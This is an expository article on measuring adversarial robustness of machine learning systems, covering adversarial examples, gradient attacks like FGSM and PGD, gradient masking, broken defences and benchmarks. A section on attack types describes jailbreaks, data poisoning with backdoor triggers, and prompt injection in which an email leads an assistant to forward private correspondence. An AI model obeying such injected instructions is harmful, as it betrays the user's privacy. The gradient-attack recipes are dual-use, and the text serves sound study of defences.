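# Measuring and Designing the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Systems

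## What is an adversarial attack on a machine learning system?

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine learning system fail by choosing its inputs or tampering with its training data. An attack can succeed even if the software has no ordinary bugs and the system rarely makes mistakes in everyday use, because attacks exploit the statistical way the system learns behaviour from examples. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving correctly under attack. Early research studied spam filters. The field then focused mostly on image classifiers, and more recently researchers have turned to language models and to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account.

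Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a common vocabulary for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency. In November 2026, NIST released a draft successor that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns a score for each possible class, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 45". The class with the highest score becomes the label. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until it labels a large set of examples correctly. To get a wrong label, an attacker has to make a wrong class score higher than the right one.

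In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network assign a different label of their choosing. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered image that looked almost the same as the original but was misclassified. They called these images adversarial examples. In one set, AlexNet, a leading image network at the time, labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

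Adversarial changes reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise does. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The altered images also caused errors in other networks. Digits altered to mislead one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, which made no errors when the digits had a somewhat larger amount of random noise. An attacker with no access to the target can therefore prepare the attack on a substitute network.

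These results come from networks that are tiny by today's standards. Other researchers had already demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004.

### How tiny changes add up

The arithmetic behind the effect is easiest to see in a classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, the case with which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began. Suppose the attacker may move each input value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move every value by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative. If there are n input values and the average size of a weight is m, the score then rises by

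ε × m × n.

The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, while n grows with the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.03, changing one value typically adds 0.0003 to the score, and changing all of them adds about 45. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.1.

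A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but at any given image it has a gradient: a list that gives, for each input value, how fast the output changes as that value changes. In a weighted sum the gradient is simply the list of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same recipe to networks, using the gradient of the loss J, the measure of error that training tries to make small:

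change = ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to the input).

They called this the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient calculation per image. With ε at 0.25, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The same type of network misclassified fewer than 1% of unaltered digits.

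Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums does not fully explain the problem. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network is close to linear between an image and its altered version, and found more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The recipe still works, and the sum above still shows why a large number of inputs helps the attacker. Researchers still debate why trained networks are so sensitive. Vassilev and colleagues mention the possibility that models rely on features of images that do not match what people perceive.

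### From image files to road signs

All these attacks edited image files. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers. A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, so they optimised one pattern against photographs of signs in varied conditions. They confined it to patches that resembled graffiti and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

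Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers that they had built themselves and whose inner workings they knew, but later accounts have exaggerated the result. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an announcement from the US defence research agency, described the target as machine learning "used by a self-driving car". A driving system also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene first, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites tests in which these stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Later attacks did fool detectors. The experiment is good evidence that adversarial examples can survive printing, distance and changing light, but weak evidence of how any particular car would behave.

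### Four kinds of attack

In the attacks described so far, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion, the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. In practice, these attacks are often crude. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the pages, without using gradients.

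Poisoning happens earlier, during training. If a spam filter learns from incoming mail, an attacker can send it spam containing many words from legitimate messages. The filter then learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking genuine mail. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Attackers have many opportunities to poison language models because developers collect training text from across the web. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on such a list and replace its content.

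A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker is the user, who might ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions, be refused, and try again with the request inside a role-play or in a language that the model's safety training barely covered.

In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their email, and one message might contain instructions to forward private correspondence to an outside address. The assistant may follow them, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The NIST taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection. Direct prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding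 instructions, overlaps with jailbreaking.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property they violate. The stop-sign stickers violate integrity, since they make the system give wrong outputs. Poisoning the spam filter violates availability, since its owner can no longer use it. Forwarding the correspondence violates privacy. For generative models, they add a fourth goal, misuse, which covers jailbreaks. Goals can also be more or less specific. Forcing the label "Speed Limit 45" is harder than forcing any label other than "stop sign".

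An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights and training data, to black-box access, where the attacker can do little more than send inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between; they might know a model's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial system, but evaluators assume it to test the system against the worst case. Secrecy alone also gives little protection. Black-box attacks on image classifiers often need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some jailbreaks that researchers developed on models with public weights also worked on closed ones.

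Depending on the attack, the attacker may be able to change the input, part of the training data, the model's weights, or a document that the model will later retrieve. The attacker may also control only part of one of these. For example, someone with stickers can alter a sign but not the trees behind it, and someone who poisons training data may control the examples but not their labels.

The last part is the budget. For poisoning, it might be a share of the training data, and for a jailbreak, it might be a number of attempts or hours of work. For altered images, it is usually a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget ε. Setting this limit requires a way to measure the size of a change.

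### Norms and the meaning of ε

A norm turns a whole list of changes into one number. The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change: square each individual change, add the squares and take the square root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, whatever happens to the other values. Take an image of three grey pixels, with changes in steps of brightness:

| Change to the three pixels | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
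|---|---|---|
| +3, −4, 0 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, +4, +4 | 6.9 | 4 |
| 0, 0, +6 | 6 | 6 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 4 permits only the first two changes, while an ℓ2 budget of 6 permits only the first and third. The ℓ∞ norm suits an attacker who alters everything slightly, whereas the ℓ2 norm allows a large change in a few places.

Much research on images uses an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255. Image files commonly store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 in either direction, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Most people would have trouble noticing the difference in a photograph.

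The size of ε can only be interpreted together with its norm. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, moving every value by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would rule out that change but would let an attacker change a single value by half its range. A reasonable ε also depends on the kind of image. Goodfellow and colleagues could justify an ε of 0.25 for handwritten digits because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and people still read the altered digits easily. A larger ε makes attacks succeed more often, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, but it can also make the change more visible.

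Evaluators care about whether the right answer has stayed the same, and norms are a proxy for this, sometimes a poor one. Stickers on a stop sign change the pixels they cover by far more than 8/255, but no driver would misread the sign. Text is even harder to measure this way, because words don't vary continuously as brightness does. Vassilev and colleagues describe a jailbreak that replaces a forbidden word with a picture of it made of keyboard characters, which gives a prompt with the same meaning as the original but almost no characters in common.

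### Why "robust" needs a threat model

A classifier that keeps the right label under every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 may still fail at 16/255, against a sticker, or after someone has poisoned its training data. These failures would not contradict the original result, which covered only changes of up to 8/255. Calling a classifier "robust" therefore doesn't specify which attacks the developer had in mind. DARPA started a research programme in 2019 because defences built for specific attacks had remained vulnerable to others. Vassilev and colleagues found that results in the field are routinely impossible to compare because papers make different assumptions and use different methods.

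A claim must state those assumptions if others are to check it. For example, it might report a classifier's robust accuracy as the percentage of test images it labels correctly when an attacker with white-box access can change each colour value by up to 8/255 to cause any wrong label. Changing any part of that description may change the percentage.

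## What does it mean to measure robustness in numbers?

Robust accuracy at a perturbation budget ε is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change the budget allows. For a classifier f and N test inputs, where each input x has a correct label y,

robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with f(x + δ) = y for every change δ of size at most ε) ÷ N.

At ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy. Above zero, its value is very hard to calculate, because an input counts as correct only if the model correctly labels every allowed version of it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives each of them up to 17 possible settings, from 8 steps down to 8 steps up. That allows up to about 10^3,780 versions of the image.

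Nobody can check every possible input, and random sampling hardly helps. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker looks for it deliberately.

### The smallest change that works

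An evaluator can measure how large a change it takes to make the model mislabel an input, instead of fixing ε and checking whether any change within that limit does so. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest such change, with r(x) = 0 if the model already mislabels x. The input counts as robust at ε exactly when r(x) is greater than ε, so a list of these distances gives the robust accuracy at every ε. Plotted against ε, robust accuracy forms a curve that starts at clean accuracy and never rises.

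Finding r(x) exactly is NP-hard (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026, *LiST*), so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large network. Evaluators instead estimate upper and lower bounds on it.

An attack that finds a successful change of size 9 shows that r(x) is at most 9, but a smaller change might also have worked. If the attack finds nothing, either the input is robust or the attack is weak. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs that survive the attacks, can therefore be too high but never too low. A proof establishes that no change up to a certain size can alter the correct label. Practical methods of proof are cautious and fail to cover some inputs that are in fact safe, so certified robust accuracy can be too low but, if the proofs are valid, never too high. At any given ε,

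certified ≤ true ≤ empirical.

Here is an example with five inputs, with all sizes in 255ths:

| Input | Proof covers changes up to | True smallest successful change | Smallest change the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| E | 9 | 12 | 14 |

At ε = 8, only E is proven robust, so certified robust accuracy is 20%. D is also robust, so true robust accuracy is 40%. C, D and E all survive the attack, so empirical robust accuracy is 60%. The empirical figure is too high because the attack missed a change of size 5 that breaks C, and the certified figure is too low because the proof for D stops one step short of the budget.

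With a real network, the evaluator would not know the middle column. At ε = 8, they could conclude only that robust accuracy is between 20% and 60%. At ε = 4, they would know that it is exactly 60%, because both bounds are 60%. How precisely the bounds determine robust accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the budget.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Most benchmarks report robust accuracy at a single ε. The defence in the table fails at 2, 4, 9, 9 and 14. Suppose a second defence, attacked on the same five images, fails at 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7. The first defence has an empirical robust accuracy of 60% at both ε = 5 and ε = 8, while the second falls from 100% to 0%.

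Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, looked for such reversals among 30 published defences. Twenty were for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and ten were for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They ranked the defences at a range of budgets using AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the best-known public ranking. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two.

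Ranks exaggerate small differences. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 defences scored between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a gain of about three points could move a defence up five places. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per test, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. Their results give good reason to distrust the exact order in a table, but they don't show that strong and weak defences routinely change places.

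Scionis and colleagues propose scoring the whole curve instead. They run a pool of attacks on each image and keep the smallest successful change that any attack finds. The curve built from these minima, called the attack frontier, is the lowest estimate of robust accuracy that the pool can produce. Adding an attack to the pool can lower the frontier but cannot raise it.

The defence frontier compares models. For each image it takes the distance from whichever defence was hardest to break, so it describes an imaginary defence that matches the best real one on every image. The Defense Optimality Index is then

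index = (area under the defence's curve) ÷ (area under the defence frontier).

The area under a robustness curve equals the average of the distances used to plot it. For the two defences above, the averages are 7.6 and 6.4. The frontier takes the larger distance for each image (6, 6, 9, 9 and 14) and averages 8.8. Dividing each defence's average by 8.8 gives indices of 86% and 73%. The first defence scores higher, but the second is the better choice if attackers are expected to stay within 5/255. The index avoids picking one budget by weighting all budgets equally, but equal weighting is also a choice.

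The two kinds of score can rank defences differently. The CIFAR-10 defence with the highest ℓ∞ index, 87.7%, came third at the usual budget of 8/255. The choice of norm matters even more. Scionis and colleagues also tested ℓ0, which counts how many values have changed, and ℓ1, which adds up the sizes of those changes. One defence trained against ℓ0 changes had the best ℓ0 index, 72.2%, but an ℓ∞ index of only 13.5%.

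All these curves are upper bounds. The pool contains only attacks that follow gradients, so a defence that makes its gradients useless would look stronger than it is. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence once a test that takes little compute puts its curve below that of an established one, because further attacks can only lower the new defence's curve. But a better attack might lower the established defence's curve even more. To prove that one defence is more robust than another on the test images, an evaluator must show that the first's certified accuracy exceeds the second's empirical accuracy.

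### Averages hide the easiest targets

The average distance can rise even if the distances for most inputs stay the same. In the table, the proofs cover an average distance of 4.4. If a new model raised the distance for E from 9 to 29 and the others didn't change, the average would nearly double to 8.4, but certified accuracy at ε = 8 would still be 20%.

Randomized smoothing proves a model's robustness using its answers on noisy copies of an input. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius. It also found that existing training methods had raised the average while consistently making models less robust on hard inputs. Sun and colleagues then matched the best published average on CIFAR-10 with tricks such as discarding hard training examples.

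Robust accuracy is also an average over test inputs. A figure of 90% doesn't show which inputs make up the other 10%, or how small a change is enough to make the model misclassify them. An attacker who can choose a target will look for those inputs.

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) tried to expose such weak points with a technique from privacy research. Early privacy studies measured how well attackers could tell, on average, whether a record was in a model's training data, and so underestimated the risk to unusual records. Later auditors planted canaries, artificial records designed to reveal the worst case.

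In Jung and Szyller's version, a canary is a deliberately mislabelled training image. They trained a reference model and used it to find images that a small change should push into another class. They gave each of these images the reference model's second-choice label, relabelling 1% or 5% of the training set, and then trained the defended model as usual. For the canaries whose false labels the defended model had learned, they searched for a change of at most 8/255 that would make that model predict the true label.

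They tested three kinds of adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. With 1% canaries on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Success of ordinary attacks | Canaries restored to true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

Under Madry training, half the usual budget was enough to recover 61% of the learned canaries. The three methods differ by only three points in robust accuracy but by 27 points in canary recovery, a difference the standard measurement would not have shown.

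Much of the 91% recovery rate seems to come from the mislabelling and not from the choice of vulnerable images, so it is not the share of ordinary images at serious risk. When Jung and Szyller also ran the Madry test with randomly chosen canaries, the model learned only 13% of the false labels, but the attack still reversed 85% of the ones it learned. A high rate makes sense for mislabelled images, because a canary's true label fits the rest of the training data and the attack only has to undo a memorised exception.

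The audit also covered defences with provable guarantees. Under randomized smoothing, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, so the guarantees held. But they were much weaker for the canaries, which the average for ordinary images would not have shown.

### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers measure security by the work an attacker must do. NIST defines security strength so that breaking a 128-bit system should take roughly 2^128 basic operations. Robust accuracy does not include a measure of this work. The budget ε limits how far the attacker can move an input, and a single gradient step takes the same amount of computation whether the limit is 1/255 or 8/255.

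In the 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared cryptography and machine learning by the attacker's chance of success, crediting the comparison to David Evans. The target in cryptography is 2^−128, and a system counts as broken at 2^−127, whereas the figure in machine learning was 2^−1, or one in two, and a defence counted as broken only when attacks always succeeded. Defences have improved since, but not by orders of magnitude. The best CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues tested kept about 68% robust accuracy at 8/255, so nearly one image in three still failed.

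Those attacks also required little computation. The largest set that Scionis and colleagues assembled used 12,000 passes through the model per image. Even at four billion elementary operations per pass, that is about 2^45 operations, which is negligible by the standards of cryptography.

The comparison with cryptography is most useful as a lesson in stating claims precisely. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except a small secret, which is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They require that the defender can easily replace the secret and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input can meet this standard, but a fixed random list of numbers added to every output cannot, because an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected output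 from the observed one.

Cryptographers define security as a game with explicit limits on the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defines the robustness of classifiers in the same way. A challenger gives the attacker an input and the ability to query the model, and the attacker wins by returning a slightly changed input that the model gets wrong. The model is robust if no attacker within a stated class can win much more often than a base rate. Limiting that class to attackers with realistic computing power would make the definition account for the computation an attack requires.

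The "work factor", which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975, is a more practical idea to borrow. Since perfect security is usually impossible, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends making attacks on machine learning systems take as much work as possible.

The analogy with cryptography fails at a basic level, however. An attacker with unlimited time could find a cryptographic key by trying every possibility, so the defender relies on the search taking too long. If an image is truly robust at ε, no adversarial example exists within that distance, and extra computing power doesn't help the attacker. When an adversarial example does exist, it is often easy to find. Cryptographers can also make the search harder by lengthening the key, but classifiers have no comparably dependable adjustment.

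Security proofs are also difficult to transfer. A typical cryptographic proof shows that breaking a system would require solving a problem that experts have long tried and failed to solve. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) proves that its classifier is at least as hard to attack as a simpler randomised one. But the proof has to assume that the simpler classifier resists attackers who cannot query it, an assumption without a comparable history of failed attempts to break it. Computational hardness can even work against the defender. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues constructed a task for which a highly robust classifier exists but, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn it.

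Cryptographic strength isn't proven either, but estimated from the best known attacks. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a new quantum attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, a family of systems meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against current US standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. The group also expects the attack to improve. An estimate of cryptographic strength can fall when someone finds a better attack, just as empirical robust accuracy can, but cryptographers start with an enormous safety margin.

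### Do real attackers make small changes?

All the figures so far assume an attacker who must stay within ε of a given input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few real attackers face that restriction. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make a change people could not detect, and found no convincing case. Spammers write their messages from scratch. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to avoid automatic detection, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

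Attackers can also exploit the mismatch between norms and human perception. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but usually counts as a large change under any of the common norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood every published attack within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

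An attacker may not need to alter images. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He thought developers should weigh clean accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect attacks. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) gives a formula for this. If a fraction q of inputs comes from attackers, hardening a model is worthwhile when

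gain under attack > ((1 − q) ÷ q) × loss without attack.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one hardened model was preferable only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. At that rate, hardening has to add about 13 points of accuracy under attack for every point of clean accuracy lost.

Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues published the main reply the following year. They accepted that norm-bounded attacks are "highly limited" and don't match real threats, but defended the measurement because it is well defined and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, who have more freedom. On this view, robustness within ε is necessary for security but not sufficient.

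The argument is convincing for an attacker who uploads image files, since that attacker can make small changes as well as large ones. It is weaker for an attacker who uses stickers, who cannot adjust every pixel a camera records. In either case, a poor score is better evidence than a good one, because a good score covers only changes within the budget. Goodfellow and his co-authors acknowledged in the 2018 paper that he had intended norm-bounded attacks as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems, and that the best solutions so far had not carried over.

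Robustness is harder to measure without such a bound, as later work on language models shows. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that a norm makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the input, so turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to. The model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so an attacker may use any text. Without a defined set of allowed changes, researchers have no ε to report, no curve to plot and no clear region for a proof to cover. Automated search also becomes less reliable, and human experts often find better attacks than algorithms do. Rando and colleagues add that even the "toy" problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved.

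## How strong must an attack be before a defence's survival counts as evidence?

Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the weaker the attack, the looser the bound. Many defences have looked strong only because their developers tested them with weak attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed adversarial-example defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective. Researchers have since repeated many of the same mistakes when testing language models.

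### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient once and moves every input value by the full ε. But a network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that looked good at the start may be a poor one halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers, takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Under an ℓ∞ budget it works as follows:

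1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image x.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss L at the current image, which gives the direction in which each value should move to increase the model's error.
3. Move every value by a small step α in that direction.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it began, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, often hundreds of times, and check whether the label has changed.

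In one line, with y as the correct label,

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α × sign(gradient of L(x_i, y) with respect to x_i)).

Despite its name, projected gradient descent changes the input to increase the loss. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, all in 255ths. If the random start puts the value at 123 and the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the changes to other pixels then make the gradient negative, the value moves back to 126.

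A related attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner looks for the smallest change that works. It maximises the loss minus a penalty on the size of the change, and repeats the search with different penalties.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

PGD needs a gradient that points somewhere useful. A defence can take this away and leave the adversarial examples where they were.

A classifier might first round each brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32. A value of 115 becomes 128, and so do 114 and 116. Changes this small don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But 111 becomes 96, so an attacker who lowers the pixel from 115 to 111, well within a budget of 8, changes the network's input by 32. The rounding makes PGD fail, but it lets a better attacker change the network's input by more than they could without it.

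Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, and a countermeasure for each:

- The defence contains an operation such as rounding that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the image through the full defence as usual, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding returned its input unchanged. The result is slightly wrong at each step and good enough over many steps.
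- The defence behaves randomly, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient from one random draw is misleading, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws.
- The defence processes the image through a long loop, which acts like an extremely deep network, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes along the way. The attacker searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the resulting images alone.

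Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of masking. Each is a result that should not occur if the gradient attack is working properly:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change. Without a limit, an attacker could swap in a picture of something else, so success should reach 100%.
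- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger ε does not produce a much higher success rate.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these symptoms as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the list does not cover every case, so it cannot be a conclusive test. They focused on defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list might be incomplete. A symptom means that the attack needs repair, but an attack that shows none may still be poor.

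### A history of broken defences

An early example is defensive distillation, in which a developer trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities of a first. The second network's scores end up so far apart that the usual loss becomes flat. If the correct class leads every other class by 200 points, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives each of the others about 10^−87 at most, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with an attack that used the raw scores, whose differences still have a slope. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of the evaluation literature, credits that result with establishing the pattern of an arms race. In another 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

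Athalye and colleagues took on a whole conference. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted nine papers in 2018 with defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Four of the seven show how far the numbers fell:

| Defence | What interfered with the gradient | Accuracy its developers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
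|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Rebuild the image, partly at random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Different on every run | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image step by step towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

In two of these cases, the original paper already contained a warning. The developers of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack. Adversarial examples prepared on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, so an attacker who knew less did better. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The developers of random resizing considered an attack that covers many more of the random choices and dismissed it as "computationally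 impossible", but averaging over random draws was enough to break the defence.

The other two of the nine defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either below its claimed accuracy. One of them, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

Defenders responded by adopting adaptive attacks, which almost no defence papers used in 2017, about a third used in 2018, and nearly all used by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then selected thirteen recent defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences and broke all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. Every group of developers that replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the defences to illustrate different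 ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate of defences in general. But almost all of the thirteen had come with an adaptive evaluation, so the result is strong evidence against taking the word "adaptive" in a paper at face value.

Tramèr and colleagues argued that developers already had the tools to test their defences properly but misused them. Some had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had built attacks that were too complicated to debug. The successful attacks were consistently simpler and as close as possible to plain gradient descent.

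Tramèr and colleagues found a subtler fault in several of the evaluations, in which the attack's loss could be high even though the attack had failed. They call such a loss inconsistent. Suppose a defence pairs a classifier with a detector, and the attack maximises the sum of two scores, one for causing a misclassification and one for evading the detector. The sum can be very high because the input completely evades the detector, while the classifier still gives the right label. Even a perfect search for the maximum would then fail to produce an adversarial example.

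Training on weak attacks can also leave a model less robust. Several papers claimed that combining their defence with adversarial training worked better than using either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the extra defence had weakened the attacks used in training.

### What a fixed set of attacks can do

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. In the same year Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated a large part of the routine work. The outcome of PGD depends on choices such as the step size, and a developer who chooses badly gets a flattering figure. Their AutoAttack leaves no such choices to the developer. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

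- **APGD-CE** is PGD with the usual classification loss. It uses Auto-PGD, which, as *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes it, adapts its own step size and adds momentum, so that each step also reflects earlier ones.
- **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss: the best wrong score minus the correct score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a defence cannot flatten it in the way that distillation flattened the usual loss.
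- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary between two classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradient. It alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help, so it can succeed where masking defeats the others.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. According to Talluri, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. The models' developers had access to the same kinds of attack, so much of the overestimate came from poor settings and masked gradients.

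RobustBench, a public leaderboard, turned this into a common standard. It fixes the dataset, norm, budget and attack, so two entries in a track differ only in the model. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares these models with ordinary ones, lists four tracks. The two CIFAR-10 tracks have 98 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The other two use ℓ∞ budgets, with 38 models at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 30 at 4/255 on ImageNet.

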